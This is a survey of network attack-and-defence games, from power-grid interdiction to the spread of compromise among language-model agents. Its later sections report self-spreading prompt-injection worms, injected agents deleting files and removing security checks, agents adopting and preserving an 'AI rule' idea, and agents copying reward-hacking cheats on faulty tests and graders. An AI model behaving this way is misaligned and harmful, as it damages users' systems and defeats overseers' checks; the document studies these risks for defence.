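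Greedy selection has no general guarantee here, because attacks don't always have diminishing returns. If a consumer has two producers, destroying only one achieves nothing, but destroying both cuts the consumer off. Shakarian and colleagues still use greedy oracles in the double-oracle algorithm, but the result is guaranteed to be exact only when the attacker has one target.

Shakarian and colleagues tested the game on Italy's high-voltage grid, modelled as 310 nodes and 361 lines, at α = 0.5. They compared the double-oracle defence with a simple rule that hardens the nodes on the most shortest paths. The two defences did about equally well against the attacker's double-oracle strategy. Against an attacker who knew the simple rule and responded to it, that rule lost 15.6 more consumers on average, probably because it left exposed some nodes that carried little load but did great damage when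 they failed. They call the difference significant, but they report p-values of up to 0.29, so the evidence is weaker than they claim.

Extra resources helped the attacker more than the defender. With one hardened node, the attacker's payoff tripled when it could attack six targets instead of one. With one target, extra hardening improved the defender's result by a factor of only 1.7. Shakarian and colleagues suspect this is because hardened nodes can still fail in the cascade. Their longest run took 12 days, so the method is not practical for much larger grids or budgets.

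### Whether a map of the grid is enough

The game's weak point is its rule for routing power. In the three-line example, the paths are equally short, so the rule would put 50 MW on each. If line 1 failed, the other two would carry 75 MW each, within their capacity of 90 MW, and there would be no cascade. Under the physical equations, however, the same failure cuts power to the whole city.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, had already criticised models that rely only on a grid's topology, the pattern of its connections. They simulated attacks and random failures on 40 areas of the eastern US grid and on a standard test grid. For each, they calculated two topological measures of damage and the blackout size in a cascade model based on the DC approximation.

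The measures showed similar trends when averaged over many simulations but often differed in individual cases. The correlation between blackout size and connectivity loss, which measures how many generators the average node can no longer reach, was 0.48 overall. Many failures with a connectivity loss below 10 per cent led to very large blackouts. The worst attack by connectivity loss was removing the nodes with the most connections, while the worst in the cascade model was removing those carrying the most power. Removing ten of these high-power nodes blacked out 72 per cent of demand on average, compared with 20 per cent for ten random nodes and 5 per cent for the ten carrying the least power. An earlier topological study that attracted attention from the press and government had concluded that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could be the most damaging.

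LaRocca, Johansson and colleagues (2013) partly defend simple models in *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models*. They point out that Hines and colleagues tested only two topological measures and did not check them against the full alternating-current equations. LaRocca and colleagues compared nine measures with those equations on the 24-node test grid, using 1,000 random sequences of node failures and 1,000 of line failures. Purely topological measures did worst, though combining several helped. A measure that also used the generators' capacity and the customers' demand did fairly well without calculating physical flows, especially when nodes failed. The DC approximation also had errors, and nearly always underestimated the loss.

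This defence of simple measures is of limited use in a game. LaRocca and colleagues studied random failures without cascades, and even there the measures were much more accurate on average than for any particular failure. An attacker looks for the most damaging failure, which a defender who relies on these measures may overlook.

Detailed models can also miss cascades if they calculate only the flows after the grid settles. *Dynamically induced cascading failures in power grids* (2017) simulates the swings in flow just after a failure, during which lines can trip. Some simulated grids that passed the N−1 test on settled flows still had large cascades.

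The 2015 study by Hines and colleagues keeps the idea of local spread but changes the network. They simulate many cascades with a physical model, then estimate how many further failures each line's failure causes on average and which lines are likely to fail next. They use these estimates to build an influence graph, which joins lines that tend to fail one after the other, wherever they are on the map. In an example with nine lines, one line's failure caused 3.8 further failures on average, while no other line's failure caused more than one. On a model of the Polish grid, cascades generated from the influence graph had almost the same distribution of sizes as those from the physical simulations.

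An influence graph resembles an independent cascade, so a defender could in principle use it with the methods developed for contagion. But its probabilities are averages over the simulated failures, and an attacker might choose an unusual combination for which they are inaccurate. In the Polish model, only 3,170 of the roughly 4.2 million pairs of components, or about one in 1,300, caused any further failure when lost together. A random double failure would almost certainly cause no further failures, but an attacker with a good model of the grid could search for the pairs that would.

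### Real attacks and real cascades

None of the best-known grid attacks of recent years caused a cascading blackout, and accidents started the best-known cascades. In 2013, gunmen damaged transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. The trade publication HSToday reports that the attack nearly blacked out parts of Silicon Valley and that repairs and clean-up cost $26 million. Nobody has identified the attackers, so their aim is unknown. The main harm was to equipment, which fits the reasoning of Salmeron and colleagues.

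In December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at their substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. A year later, malware opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off part of the city for about an hour. Neither outage spread beyond the parts of the grid that the attackers had disconnected. The same was true in September 2025, when arsonists set fire to two pylons in Berlin and cut off about 50,000 customers.

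The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a cascade, but investigators found no evidence of a cyber-attack. Rising voltage caused generators to disconnect, which raised the voltage further and caused more to disconnect. The DC approximation treats voltage as fixed, so interdiction models that rely on it cannot represent such a cascade, whether an accident or an attacker starts it.

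## Which attacker to plan for: worst-case, random, error-prone or unknown

The blackout in Spain and Portugal had no attacker, while the arsonists in Berlin chose their pylons deliberately. A grid company has to prepare for both kinds of event with one budget, and the best defence against one can be a poor defence against the other. Modellers usually make one of four assumptions about where a cascade starts:

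- A worst-case seeder picks the most damaging seeds available. A defender who plans for this seeder gets a guarantee, because no other attacker can do more harm.
- A random outbreak starts at a node chosen by chance. Storms and equipment faults don't look for weak points, so a defender who expects them to will protect the wrong nodes.
- A boundedly rational seeder picks better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Finding the best seeds is NP-hard, so real attackers have to rely partly on guesswork.
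- A seeder of unknown type could be any of several attackers. Few defenders know who will attack them, but they may be able to say how likely each possibility is.

### One network, four attackers

A network has two separate clusters, one of 60 nodes and one of 40. One seed brings down its whole cluster unless the defender has shielded that cluster, and the defender can shield only one.

If the seed lands on a node drawn uniformly at random, the defender should always shield the 60-node cluster. The seed then hits the other cluster 40 per cent of the time, so the average loss is 0.4 × 40 = 16 nodes. But a worst-case seeder who sees the shield, or guesses that the defender always protects the larger cluster, will seed the smaller one, and the defender will lose 40 nodes.

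A defender who can hide the shield can do better against this seeder by shielding the 60-node cluster with probability 0.6 and the 40-node cluster with probability 0.4. A seed then succeeds 40 per cent of the time in the larger cluster and 60 per cent in the smaller one. Either seed takes 24 nodes on average, so the defender loses an average of 24 nodes to both a random seed and a worst-case seeder who knows the odds.

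The usual model of an error-prone attacker is the logit model, also called quantal response. The attacker picks each option with probability proportional to its weight, exp(λ × payoff). At λ = 0 every option is equally likely, and as λ grows the attacker comes closer to a best response. If λ = 0.05 and the defender always shields the 60-node cluster, seeding that cluster has a payoff of 0 and a weight of 1, while seeding the 40-node cluster has a payoff of 40 and a weight of e², or about 7.4. The attacker therefore seeds the smaller cluster 88 per cent of the time and takes about 35 nodes on average.

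| Defence | Random seed | Logit seeder | Worst-case seeder who knows only the odds | Worst-case seeder who sees the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always shield the 60 | 16 | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| 60/40 draw | 24 | 24 | 24 | 48 |

A defender who prepares for a random outbreak but meets a worst-case seeder loses 40 nodes instead of 24, a difference of 16. The opposite mistake adds 8 nodes to the loss. Treating the logit seeder as worst-case adds almost nothing, because even the best draw against it, which shields the 60 about 64 per cent of the time, loses 23.8. Treating it as random adds about 11. The coefficient λ would have to fall to about 0.01 before always shielding the 60 did as well as the 60/40 draw.

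These comparisons all hold only if the seeder can't see where the shield is. If the seeder can see it, the draw loses 48, and always shielding the 60 is the best defence against every attacker in the table, so the defender doesn't need to decide which one to expect.

The logit figure also depends on what the modeller counts as an option. If the seeder chooses among 100 nodes instead of two clusters, the same λ gives a loss of 33. The definition of an option matters even for a random seeder (λ = 0), which causes a loss of 20 when choosing between clusters and 16 when choosing among nodes.

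### Random outbreaks and the surviving rate

In 2009, Cai and Wang introduced the surviving rate for the firefighter problem, which is the average share of nodes saved when a fire starts at a random node. A high rate is a poor guide to how well a network withstands deliberate attacks. One example is a star with a hub and 99 leaves, where the defender can protect one node per step. If the fire starts at a leaf, the defender protects the hub and loses only that leaf. If an attacker starts it at the hub, the defender can save only one leaf and the other 99 nodes burn. The surviving rate is still (99 × 99 + 1)/100², or about 98 per cent, because a random fire rarely starts at the hub.

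Esperet, van den Heuvel and colleagues (2011), in *Fire Containment in Planar Graphs*, proved that four firefighters per step are enough to save some fixed share of any planar graph on average, however large it is. If the graph has no triangles, two are enough, but one is not. For example, if two hubs are both linked to all the other nodes, one firefighter per step can save only two nodes wherever the fire starts, so the share saved approaches zero as the graph grows.

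The proof relies heavily on the fire starting at a random node. It divides the nodes into two groups: if the fire starts in the first, the defender can contain it almost at once, and if it starts in the second, the defender lets everything burn. The proof then shows that the second group is at most a fixed multiple of the size of the first. For planar graphs that multiple is 2,709, which guarantees an average saving of only 1 node in 2,712. The average may be far higher on most planar graphs, but an arsonist would start the fire in the second group, where this strategy saves nothing.

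### Planning for mistakes

*Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary* (Mai, Bose and colleagues, 2023) applies the logit model to an intruder who travels through a network. The defender chooses the probability of guarding each critical node, and the intruder then picks a path with probability proportional to exp(U/μ), where U is the total payoff along the path. The intruder makes more mistakes when μ is larger, and λ = 0.05 in the two-cluster example corresponds to μ = 20. The defender's problem is similar to defending against a cascade, although the intruder follows a single path.

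A network can have exponentially many paths, so Mai and colleagues avoid listing them. They work backwards from the destination, calculating the total weight of all paths from each node using the totals at the nodes it leads to. A harder difficulty is that the defender's problem can have many local optima, which are plans that no small change improves but that are far from the best. They prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard when the intruder makes no mistakes (μ = 0), but the proof doesn't cover error-prone intruders.

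The defender can approximate the best plan by solving a simpler problem in which the intruder can pass only one critical node on its way. In that problem, every local optimum is also the best plan overall. The loss from using its solution in the real problem has a bound that depends on two ratios, which compare the weight of paths through several critical nodes with the weight of paths through just one. If both ratios are at most 0.1 and the defender's rewards are never negative, the defender gets at least 83 per cent of the best possible reward. If both are 1, the guarantee falls to 25 per cent.

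In tests on random networks of 20 to 100 nodes, the method took less than five minutes. A simpler method without the restricted first stage achieved 94 to almost 100 per cent of the full method's value. Four fifths of the nodes in these networks were critical, so most paths probably crossed several of them and the formal guarantee was probably weak. The results show that a defender can compute a plan against a logit attacker, but they are no evidence that real attackers behave like one, because Mai and colleagues chose the value of μ themselves.

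### How people behave in experiments

Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021), in *Network defense and behavioral biases*, had 91 students defend small networks against a computer. Each student divided 24 units of defence among the edges, and the computer then used that allocation to attack along the weakest path. In one network, two paths to the target shared an edge, and each also had two edges of its own. An edge with x units stopped an attack with probability 1 − exp(−x/18.2).

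The best plan puts all 24 units on the shared edge and stops 73 per cent of attacks. Woods and colleagues expected many students to put some units on the other edges, because people tend to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones. A student with this bias overrates the protection from one or two units on each of those edges. A student with a fairly strong bias would put between six and seven units there and stop about 68 per cent of attacks.

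To measure the bias separately, they had the students choose routes as attackers. In one example, the first route had two stages with success chances of 42 and 41 per cent, or 17 per cent overall, and the second had a 6 per cent stage followed by one that was certain to succeed. The first route is almost three times as likely to succeed, but someone who greatly overrates a 6 per cent chance may prefer the second.

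Students' scores on this test were related to how they defended every network, even where probability weighting, the bias the experiment set out to test, should have made no difference, such as in a network with an edge that nobody had any reason to defend. A closer analysis found that some students spread their units evenly, while others preferred to stop the attacker early or late along the path, even though the timing didn't affect their payment. Spreading units evenly weakens the defence much more than probability weighting does, since it stops only about 55 per cent of attacks on the network with the shared edge. Some evidence for probability weighting remained after Woods and colleagues allowed for these habits, so the fitted model explained part of the behaviour but missed some large mistakes.

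These were mistakes by defenders. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) describes an earlier model by Pita and colleagues that provides some evidence about attackers. In this model, the attacker's beliefs lie somewhere between the defender's true odds and equal odds for every defence. Planning for such attackers brought significant gains in experiments.

However, these gains can disappear suddenly. In the two-cluster example, a seeder who thinks the shield is equally likely to be on either cluster expects to gain 30 nodes by seeding the larger and 20 by seeding the smaller. It seeds the larger, so a defender who always shields that 60-node cluster loses nothing. This works as long as the seeder gives more than 80 per cent weight to the equal-odds assumption. At 79 per cent, the seeder switches to the smaller cluster and the defender loses 40 nodes, so a small error in fitting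 the model can turn the best defence into a bad one.

Woods and colleagues cite this kind of error as a reason to plan for the worst case. A defender who tries to describe every possible attacker has to make many assumptions that may be wrong, whereas preparing for the most capable attacker secures a minimum level of protection against all of them.

### Attackers who know the network better

Local insurgents usually know who influences whom better than a foreign army does. *Bayesian Security Games for Controlling Contagion* (Tsai, Qian and colleagues, 2013) adds this advantage to the counterinsurgency game. In a Bayesian game, a player doesn't know the opponent's type, only how likely each type is. Here each type is a possible network, and only the attacker knows which one is real.

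The double-oracle algorithm can solve this game, but it needs a separate best response for each type of attacker, and ten uncertain edges give 1,024 types. *Security Games for Controlling Contagion Under Asymmetric Information* (2013), a longer account of the same project, shows that computing how much one extra edge changes the expected spread is #P-hard.

Ignoring the uncertainty can, in principle, lead to unlimited losses. Suppose the cluster of 40 has a link, unknown to the defender, to 1,000 more nodes that the attacker cannot seed directly. A defender who always shields the cluster of 60 expects to lose at most 40 nodes but can lose 1,040. The loss from missing that one link grows with the size of the hidden group.

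In the experiments, however, crude defences were usually almost as good as the optimal one. Tsai and colleagues generated networks of 40 nodes with up to 64 types, and each side picked two nodes. The researchers drew one or two types at random, solved the game as if no others existed and then tested the resulting defence against all of them. They tested more than 200 variations, including social networks of 80 to 100 people in Indian villages, and found that two to five sampled types were enough.

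The best defences against different types relied largely on the same core group of nodes, so a defence built for one network also worked on the others. This was not because any defence would do, as most choices of nodes did much worse than the best ones.

Crude defences did least well when the defender didn't know which nodes were the hubs. On networks made up of dense communities, a hidden hub can connect communities that would otherwise be separate. Even the optimal defence was then only about 10 per cent better than a random choice, so the defender gave up little by using a cruder one. Tsai and colleagues also describe networks of equal communities in which the influential node is in a different place for each type. The best defence against one type is then the worst against all the others, so sampling a single type can fail badly.

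The main experiments involved only mild uncertainty, with at most six doubtful edges or a few unidentified hubs. The attackers all had the same goal and differed only in which network they faced. *Security Games for Controlling Contagion Under Asymmetric Information* mentions a study by Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe in which simple methods were not close to optimal when the defender was unsure about the payoffs.

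*Network Security under Heterogeneous Cyber-Risk Profiles and Contagion* (Botteghi, Centonze and colleagues, 2026) studies contagion games in which the attacker and the defender value nodes differently. In the two-cluster example, the defender can gain from knowing the attacker's values. Suppose the attacker values each node in the smaller cluster twice as much as one in the larger, so the smaller cluster is worth 80 to it and the larger 60. If the defender shields the larger cluster with a probability just above 3/7 and the attacker knows the odds, the attacker seeds the smaller cluster and the defender loses about 17 nodes on average, compared with 24 under the 60/40 draw. But if the attacker cares only about the number of nodes, it seeds the larger cluster and the defender loses about 34, while the loss under the 60/40 draw is still 24.

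### What the attacker can see

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) compares three attackers who differ only in what they know about the defence. The first sees where the defender has put its sensors, the second has uncertain beliefs about them, and the third is blind and assumes that every placement is equally likely. The defender doesn't know where the intruder is, so it prepares for one at any node. The intruder advances while the defender is away and completes an average of two steps before the defender returns. In that time, it has a 44 per cent chance of completing a two-step route and a 13 per cent chance of completing a five-step one.

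On the attack graph of a warehouse robot, the same sensor placement was best against all three attackers, regardless of what they knew, because the graph has 16 nodes and most routes pass through a few bottlenecks. With five sensors placed this way, the attacker succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent when the defender guarded only the shortest routes.

The best placements did differ on a 33-node graph of a web application with several independent routes to its targets. Five well-placed sensors reduced the attacker's success to 9 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent for guarding the shortest routes. When the attacker can easily switch routes, its beliefs about the sensors affect which route it takes, so the defender has to account for those beliefs.

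Kouam and Rass suggest that a defender could plant misleading clues to shape an attacker's beliefs. Suppose an intruder has two equally good routes and the defender has one sensor. An intruder who sees the sensor takes the other route. An intruder who wrongly believes the first route is slightly better guarded takes the second, so the defender can put the sensor there. But their blind attacker does not consider where a sensible defender would put its sensors. The model allows only fixed placements, so an attacker who can solve the same optimisation problem can work out the placement without seeing it. Hiding a fixed defence may therefore help less than the model implies.

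A random draw doesn't have this weakness, and it can still be the better choice when the shield's location sometimes leaks. If the seeder in the two-cluster example learns where the shield is with probability s and otherwise knows only the odds, the 60/40 draw loses 24 + 24s on average, which is better than always shielding the 60 as long as s is below 2/3.

Visibility also affects how much separate defenders spend, as Acemoglu and colleagues and Cerdeiro and colleagues found on networks. In *Contagion and Observability In Security Domains*, Bachrach, Draief and Goyal (2016) isolate the effect with two defenders who each have an asset worth 1. If a defender spends s on security, an attack on it succeeds with probability 1/(1 + s). A successful attack may spread to the other defender, whose own security may stop it. An attacker who sees the spending attacks the less protected defender.

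When attacks cannot spread, each defender tries to outspend the other. They spend 0.67 each on average, which leaves them with an expected payoff of zero. If neither spent anything, one asset would survive and their average payoff would be 0.5 each. Bachrach and colleagues conclude that a government should tax security spending when attackers can observe it, instead of subsidising it as economists usually recommend for contagious risks.

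Their formulas support this advice much less strongly when attacks spread easily. As spread becomes almost certain, average spending falls to about 0.22, because diverting an attack to a neighbour helps little if it then comes back. The best joint level of spending rises from zero to about 0.17, so the excess nearly disappears. If an attack that is certain to spread strikes at random, each defender spends nothing, and a subsidy would help. In an example with three spending levels, defenders can spend too little even when the attacker is watching, if security is expensive enough.

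### When each assumption makes sense

Treating the outbreak as random is reasonable when its source doesn't react to the defence and deliberate attacks are rare. How rare they must be depends on the network. In the two-cluster example, suppose the seed comes from a worst-case seeder who knows the odds with probability r, and from chance otherwise. Always shielding the 60 loses 16 + 24r nodes on average and the 60/40 draw loses 24, so the defender should always shield the 60 if r is below 1/3 and use the draw if it is above. On the star with 99 leaves, a random fire burns about 2 nodes on average and a deliberate one burns 99, so deliberate fires account for most of the expected damage once they make up more than 2 per cent of all fires.

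The worst case is the safer assumption when attackers can study the defence, when the defender has no reliable data about them, or when the defender could not recover from one severe loss. Planning for it also gives up little protection against other attackers when a few bottlenecks determine the best defence anyway, as on the robot's attack graph.

A fitted model of error-prone attackers needs records of many attacks by similar people, who must keep behaving the same way after the defence changes. Even then, the defender can limit the damage from a bad fit by setting a maximum acceptable worst-case loss. In the two-cluster example, a defender who accepts a worst case of 28 instead of 24 can shield the cluster of 60 up to 70 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent, the loss from a random seed falls from 24 to 22.

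The Bayesian approach suits a defender who can list the main possibilities and give them rough probabilities, for example when it knows most of the network but is unsure about a few edges. Experiments by Tsai and colleagues suggest that the defender can solve the game for a handful of sampled types, but it should test the result on types left out of the sample, especially ones with different hubs or aims. If it cannot assign rough probabilities to the types, it can choose the defence that minimises its largest loss against any type.

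## How compromise spreads among language-model agents

To use any of these games, a defender must know how a cascade passes from one node to the next. Engineers can calculate this for a power grid from the laws of physics, but researchers have to measure it for language-model agents, and most of the measurements date from 2026.

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads inputs, uses tools such as a file editor or an email account, and exchanges messages or files with others. The model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so someone who can put text in front of an agent may be able to change what it does. This attack is called prompt injection. A compromise is self-propagating if an agent that adopts the injected instruction or goal also passes it to other agents.

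### Messages, files and delegated tasks

The simplest way for compromise to spread is through messages. Agents that work together read each other's messages and often act on them without checking where the content came from. In a group chat, a compromised agent doesn't have to choose a target, because every agent in the chat may read what it posts.

Shared files and stored memory let a compromise outlast the conversation where it began. Many agents carry only their saved files from one session to the next. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe the attack in three steps. An agent saves text from the attacker, reloads it later, and then does something risky, such as messaging another agent. Some agents run on a schedule and check a file of pending tasks, so the second and third steps can happen without further action by anyone.

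The third channel is delegation. Agents often have different permissions, and one agent may ask another to do what it cannot do itself, so an attacker who compromises one agent can use the permissions of another. In one of Zha and Wang's tests, a compromised agent that could only handle files and messages passed instructions to an agent that could run commands, and the second agent carried them out.

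Zha and Wang also switched off permissions one at a time. Without messaging, the compromise stayed in the first agent but could not spread, while without file writing it could spread but did not last. Removing both stopped the attack but also stopped the agents from doing their normal work.

The first demonstrations date from 2024, when Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II, a self-copying prompt that spread between email assistants that stored incoming messages and later retrieved them. That October, Lee and Tiwari (2024) presented Prompt Infection, an attack in which malicious prompts copy themselves from agent to agent.

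### Worms in existing agent software

In May 2026, Zha and Wang tested three open-source frameworks for running agents on their own isolated systems. They searched the source code automatically and found 31 files or other stores from which saved text could return to the model's input. In each framework, a single message from an account with no special permissions started a chain that infected three agents with no further human action. Another three-agent chain crossed between frameworks. The speed of infection depended mainly on how often the agents woke, so agents that wake every few minutes could infect each other quickly.

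These tests show that such chains are possible but give little evidence of how often they succeed, because most of the results are only a yes or a no. The main exception is a compliance rate of 100 per cent for both single and multiple hops, but Zha and Wang measured it on only two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were already old by then.

Their defence tracks text that came from outside. An agent cannot reload a file containing such text while it still has permission to take risky actions, and it loses some permissions after reading outside material. The defence blocked every chain they had demonstrated, although they tried it on only one of the three frameworks. They also proved that no worm of this kind can persist if the software detects every relevant read and labels everything the agent writes afterwards as suspect. That condition is hard to meet for an agent whose job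 is mostly to read other people's text.

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a related finding from GPT-Red, a model that attacks OpenAI's other models. OpenAI explains that GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again, and that the company uses these attacks in training. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), GPT-Red found injections in June that made an agent carry out a harmful task and copy the injection into an outgoing email, a file or a code comment. In one simulation the agent deleted a folder of reports, and in another it removed a security check from software.

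OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulations. The published examples show one agent copying the injection, but not a second agent reading the copy and acting on it, so they don't establish how easily the compromise spreads. The email and file examples used internal versions based on GPT-5.4-mini, and a longer example in the chat program Slack used GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since made self-copying one of GPT-Red's training goals, so that future models learn to resist it.

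### Spreading an idea through a coding team

The most detailed study of spread between agents is *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026), which uses that term for ideas or goals that make the agents adopting them pass them on. In the first experiment, six agents worked on a software project for 30 turns each. Five had ordinary coding instructions and could edit shared files, run commands, keep a private memory file and message one another. The sixth, the seed, was instructed to spread an idea and could only send messages.

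The researchers compared two layouts. In the fully connected one, the seed could message all five teammates. In the other, it could message only one, which could then message the rest, so the idea took two hops to reach most of the team.

At the end, the software warned each of the five agents that it was about to lose the conversation and asked it to write down what mattered. Another language model then scored the memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, for clearly advocating the idea, counted as an infection. This test is strict, since for one of the ideas an agent that merely passed the message on scored 1 and so didn't count as infected. The researchers had also tried scoring the whole record of each session, but those scores were unreliable because agents sometimes went along with an idea in messages without adopting it.

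Two of the ideas, whale conservation and moral consideration for AI systems, were mostly harmless. The other two were world dominance by a single country and AI rule over humans. The researchers used a language model to revise the seed's instructions repeatedly and kept the versions that spread best. The results therefore describe messages tuned to spread, which should do better than an attacker's first draft.

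Harmless ideas spread in a wide range of models, though AI welfare did not spread in DeepSeek V3.2, which failed to write to its memory file, apparently because it lacked the ability. The idea of AI rule spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Zha and Wang had concluded that the weakness lies mainly in how agent software is built, but the two models they tested always complied, so their tests could not have revealed such differences between models.

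Few agents became infected in the two-hop layout because the agent in the middle usually failed to pass the idea on. The researchers had tuned the messages on the fully connected layout, so part of the drop may come from the tuning rather than the extra hop.

Infected agents often stopped doing their assigned work. One team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents began writing software to translate whale calls. Gemini agents that had adopted the idea of AI rule wrote files to preserve it and discussed isolating teammates that had not adopted it. More serious steps were rare, and an agent sent commands to the cloud system it was running on in only 1 of 20 trials.

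### From one agent to the next

A large cascade requires each newly infected agent to infect others. To measure this, Papadopoulos and colleagues had agents meet in pairs for ten turns each. The software then deleted the conversation and kept only each agent's files. If those files were likely to make the second agent spread the idea, that agent went on to meet others that had not yet encountered the idea. The researchers fixed the number of meetings at each hop, so the share that ended in infection estimates the transmission rate at that hop.

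Some ideas survived ten hops but changed as each agent put them in its own words. In one chain, a message about American dominance turned into a note about the agents' dependence on a common type of computer and operating system. Agents kept passing on the note, so a game that counts infected nodes would score this as a success for the attacker, even though the note no longer served the attacker's purpose.

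Instructions to perform an action lasted better, because agents usually passed on the text unchanged. The four actions the researchers tested ranged from creating a file with an advertisement to deleting a user's files. What happened at each meeting depended largely on where the infected agent had stored the instructions:

| Infected agent | Infected the other agent | Did not pass the instructions on | Other agent did not adopt them |
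|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, stored in a file that loads automatically | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, stored in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Of the later agents, 88 per cent were of the first kind and 12 per cent of the second, so the average transmission rate after the first hop was about 50 per cent. Many failures happened because the infected agent never raised the subject. When a later agent of the first kind passed the instructions on, the other agent adopted them in 55 of 77 cases (about 71 per cent).

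Resistance depended on the content as well as the model. GPT-5.4 had been immune to the idea of AI rule, but it was about as susceptible to these action instructions as Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even the first agent refused the instructions in its own file and warned the agent it met.

Agents with a coding task spread the instructions less, mostly because the work distracted them. Agents who were told they were meeting on a social network trusted the messages less.

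The strongest protection was a short paragraph in an agent's standing instructions that described self-spreading ideas and told the agent not to pass them on. This warning stopped the action instructions completely in the main tests. The researchers then revised those instructions over 15 rounds to get past it, testing more than 150 versions on Claude Haiku 4.5. None spread beyond the first hop, and the one version they single out made that hop about 5 per cent of the time.

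The warning worked so well partly because it told agents to look for requests to pass a message on, and all of these messages had to make that request openly. It might do less against a compromise that makes no such request. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a bias towards a concept by using text with no apparent connection to that concept, so an agent looking for suspicious requests would find nothing to refuse. The bias weakened as it passed through a network of six agents, but it did not disappear.

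Spread also proved much harder in a crowded setting. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a small copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, where the instructions competed with unrelated posts. No version infected an agent at the second hop unless the researchers added ordinary malicious software that rewrote the agent's files. They also searched about 700,000 real Moltbook posts, after removing those from a large spam campaign, and found roughly 2,000 attempts at this kind of spread but no clear case of sustained spread from agent to agent. Seven accounts posting at regular intervals drove the most prominent attempt, and when they stopped, the other posts soon stopped too.

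### Cheating that needs no attacker

In all of these experiments, a person or another program planted the first compromise. Bad behaviour can also start within the group. Vaid studied this in November 2026, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The rules required agents to report the faulty test and forbade writing code just to satisfy it, a form of reward hacking, or cheating to pass an automatic check.

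Some of the agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. The record was empty in the first round, but 33 per cent of the agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see the sentence.

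Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped, but it did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Models also differed sharply. Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

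Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. Vaid planted only the first cheater, so some of this gap may reflect circumstances that made whole groups of neighbours more likely to cheat. Cheating also depended on the problem, since none of the 3,055 submissions on a second problem broke the rule.

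Import AI (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's account of a similar case in a group of 100 agents working on 71 open mathematical problems. The agents had solved 37 of the problems in about an hour when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library and later through direct messages, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

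It is hard to tell from such incidents how much agents influence each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case where agents used a message board to share ways to cheat. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so many of those that used it might have cheated without it. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem in the cases where the researcher decided which record each agent received.

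For a defender, cheating that arises this way is more like a random outbreak than an attack, since nobody picks the most damaging seeds. But the seeds are not independent, because the same misleading sentence or faulty test can lead a third of the agents to cheat at once. The defender then faces many seeds in the first round.

### What a game model would need to know

The first quantity is the transmission rate. If each meeting passes on the compromise with probability p, the cascade tends to grow when an infected agent meets more than 1/p uninfected ones. The chain experiment measured a rate of 50 per cent, which puts the threshold at two agents. The rate may be far lower for newer models. The Hacker News (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. If that were the rate between agents, an infected agent would have to meet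 about 2,000 uninfected ones for the cascade to grow. However, OpenAI was measuring attacks by GPT-Red, and an agent may trust a teammate's message more. Researchers have good estimates for particular models, messages and tasks, but a defender cannot assume that these rates apply to an edge in its own network.

The second is whether one contact is enough or several are needed. Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents in each condition. The last column below shows what to expect if each cheat in view had the same independent chance of converting an agent, as in an independent cascade:

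| Model | No cheats in view | One | Three | Three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | almost 100% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 89% |

Contact with one affected neighbour produces most of the effect, so a rule that requires several would be wrong here. But the independent cascade model overstates the effect of further contacts, at least for gpt-5.6-terra, probably because an agent that resists one cheat tends to resist the next.

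Honest neighbours also affect whether an agent cheats, which neither of the standard models allows for. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A warning from one honest agent reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In another experiment, however, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if it had no label.

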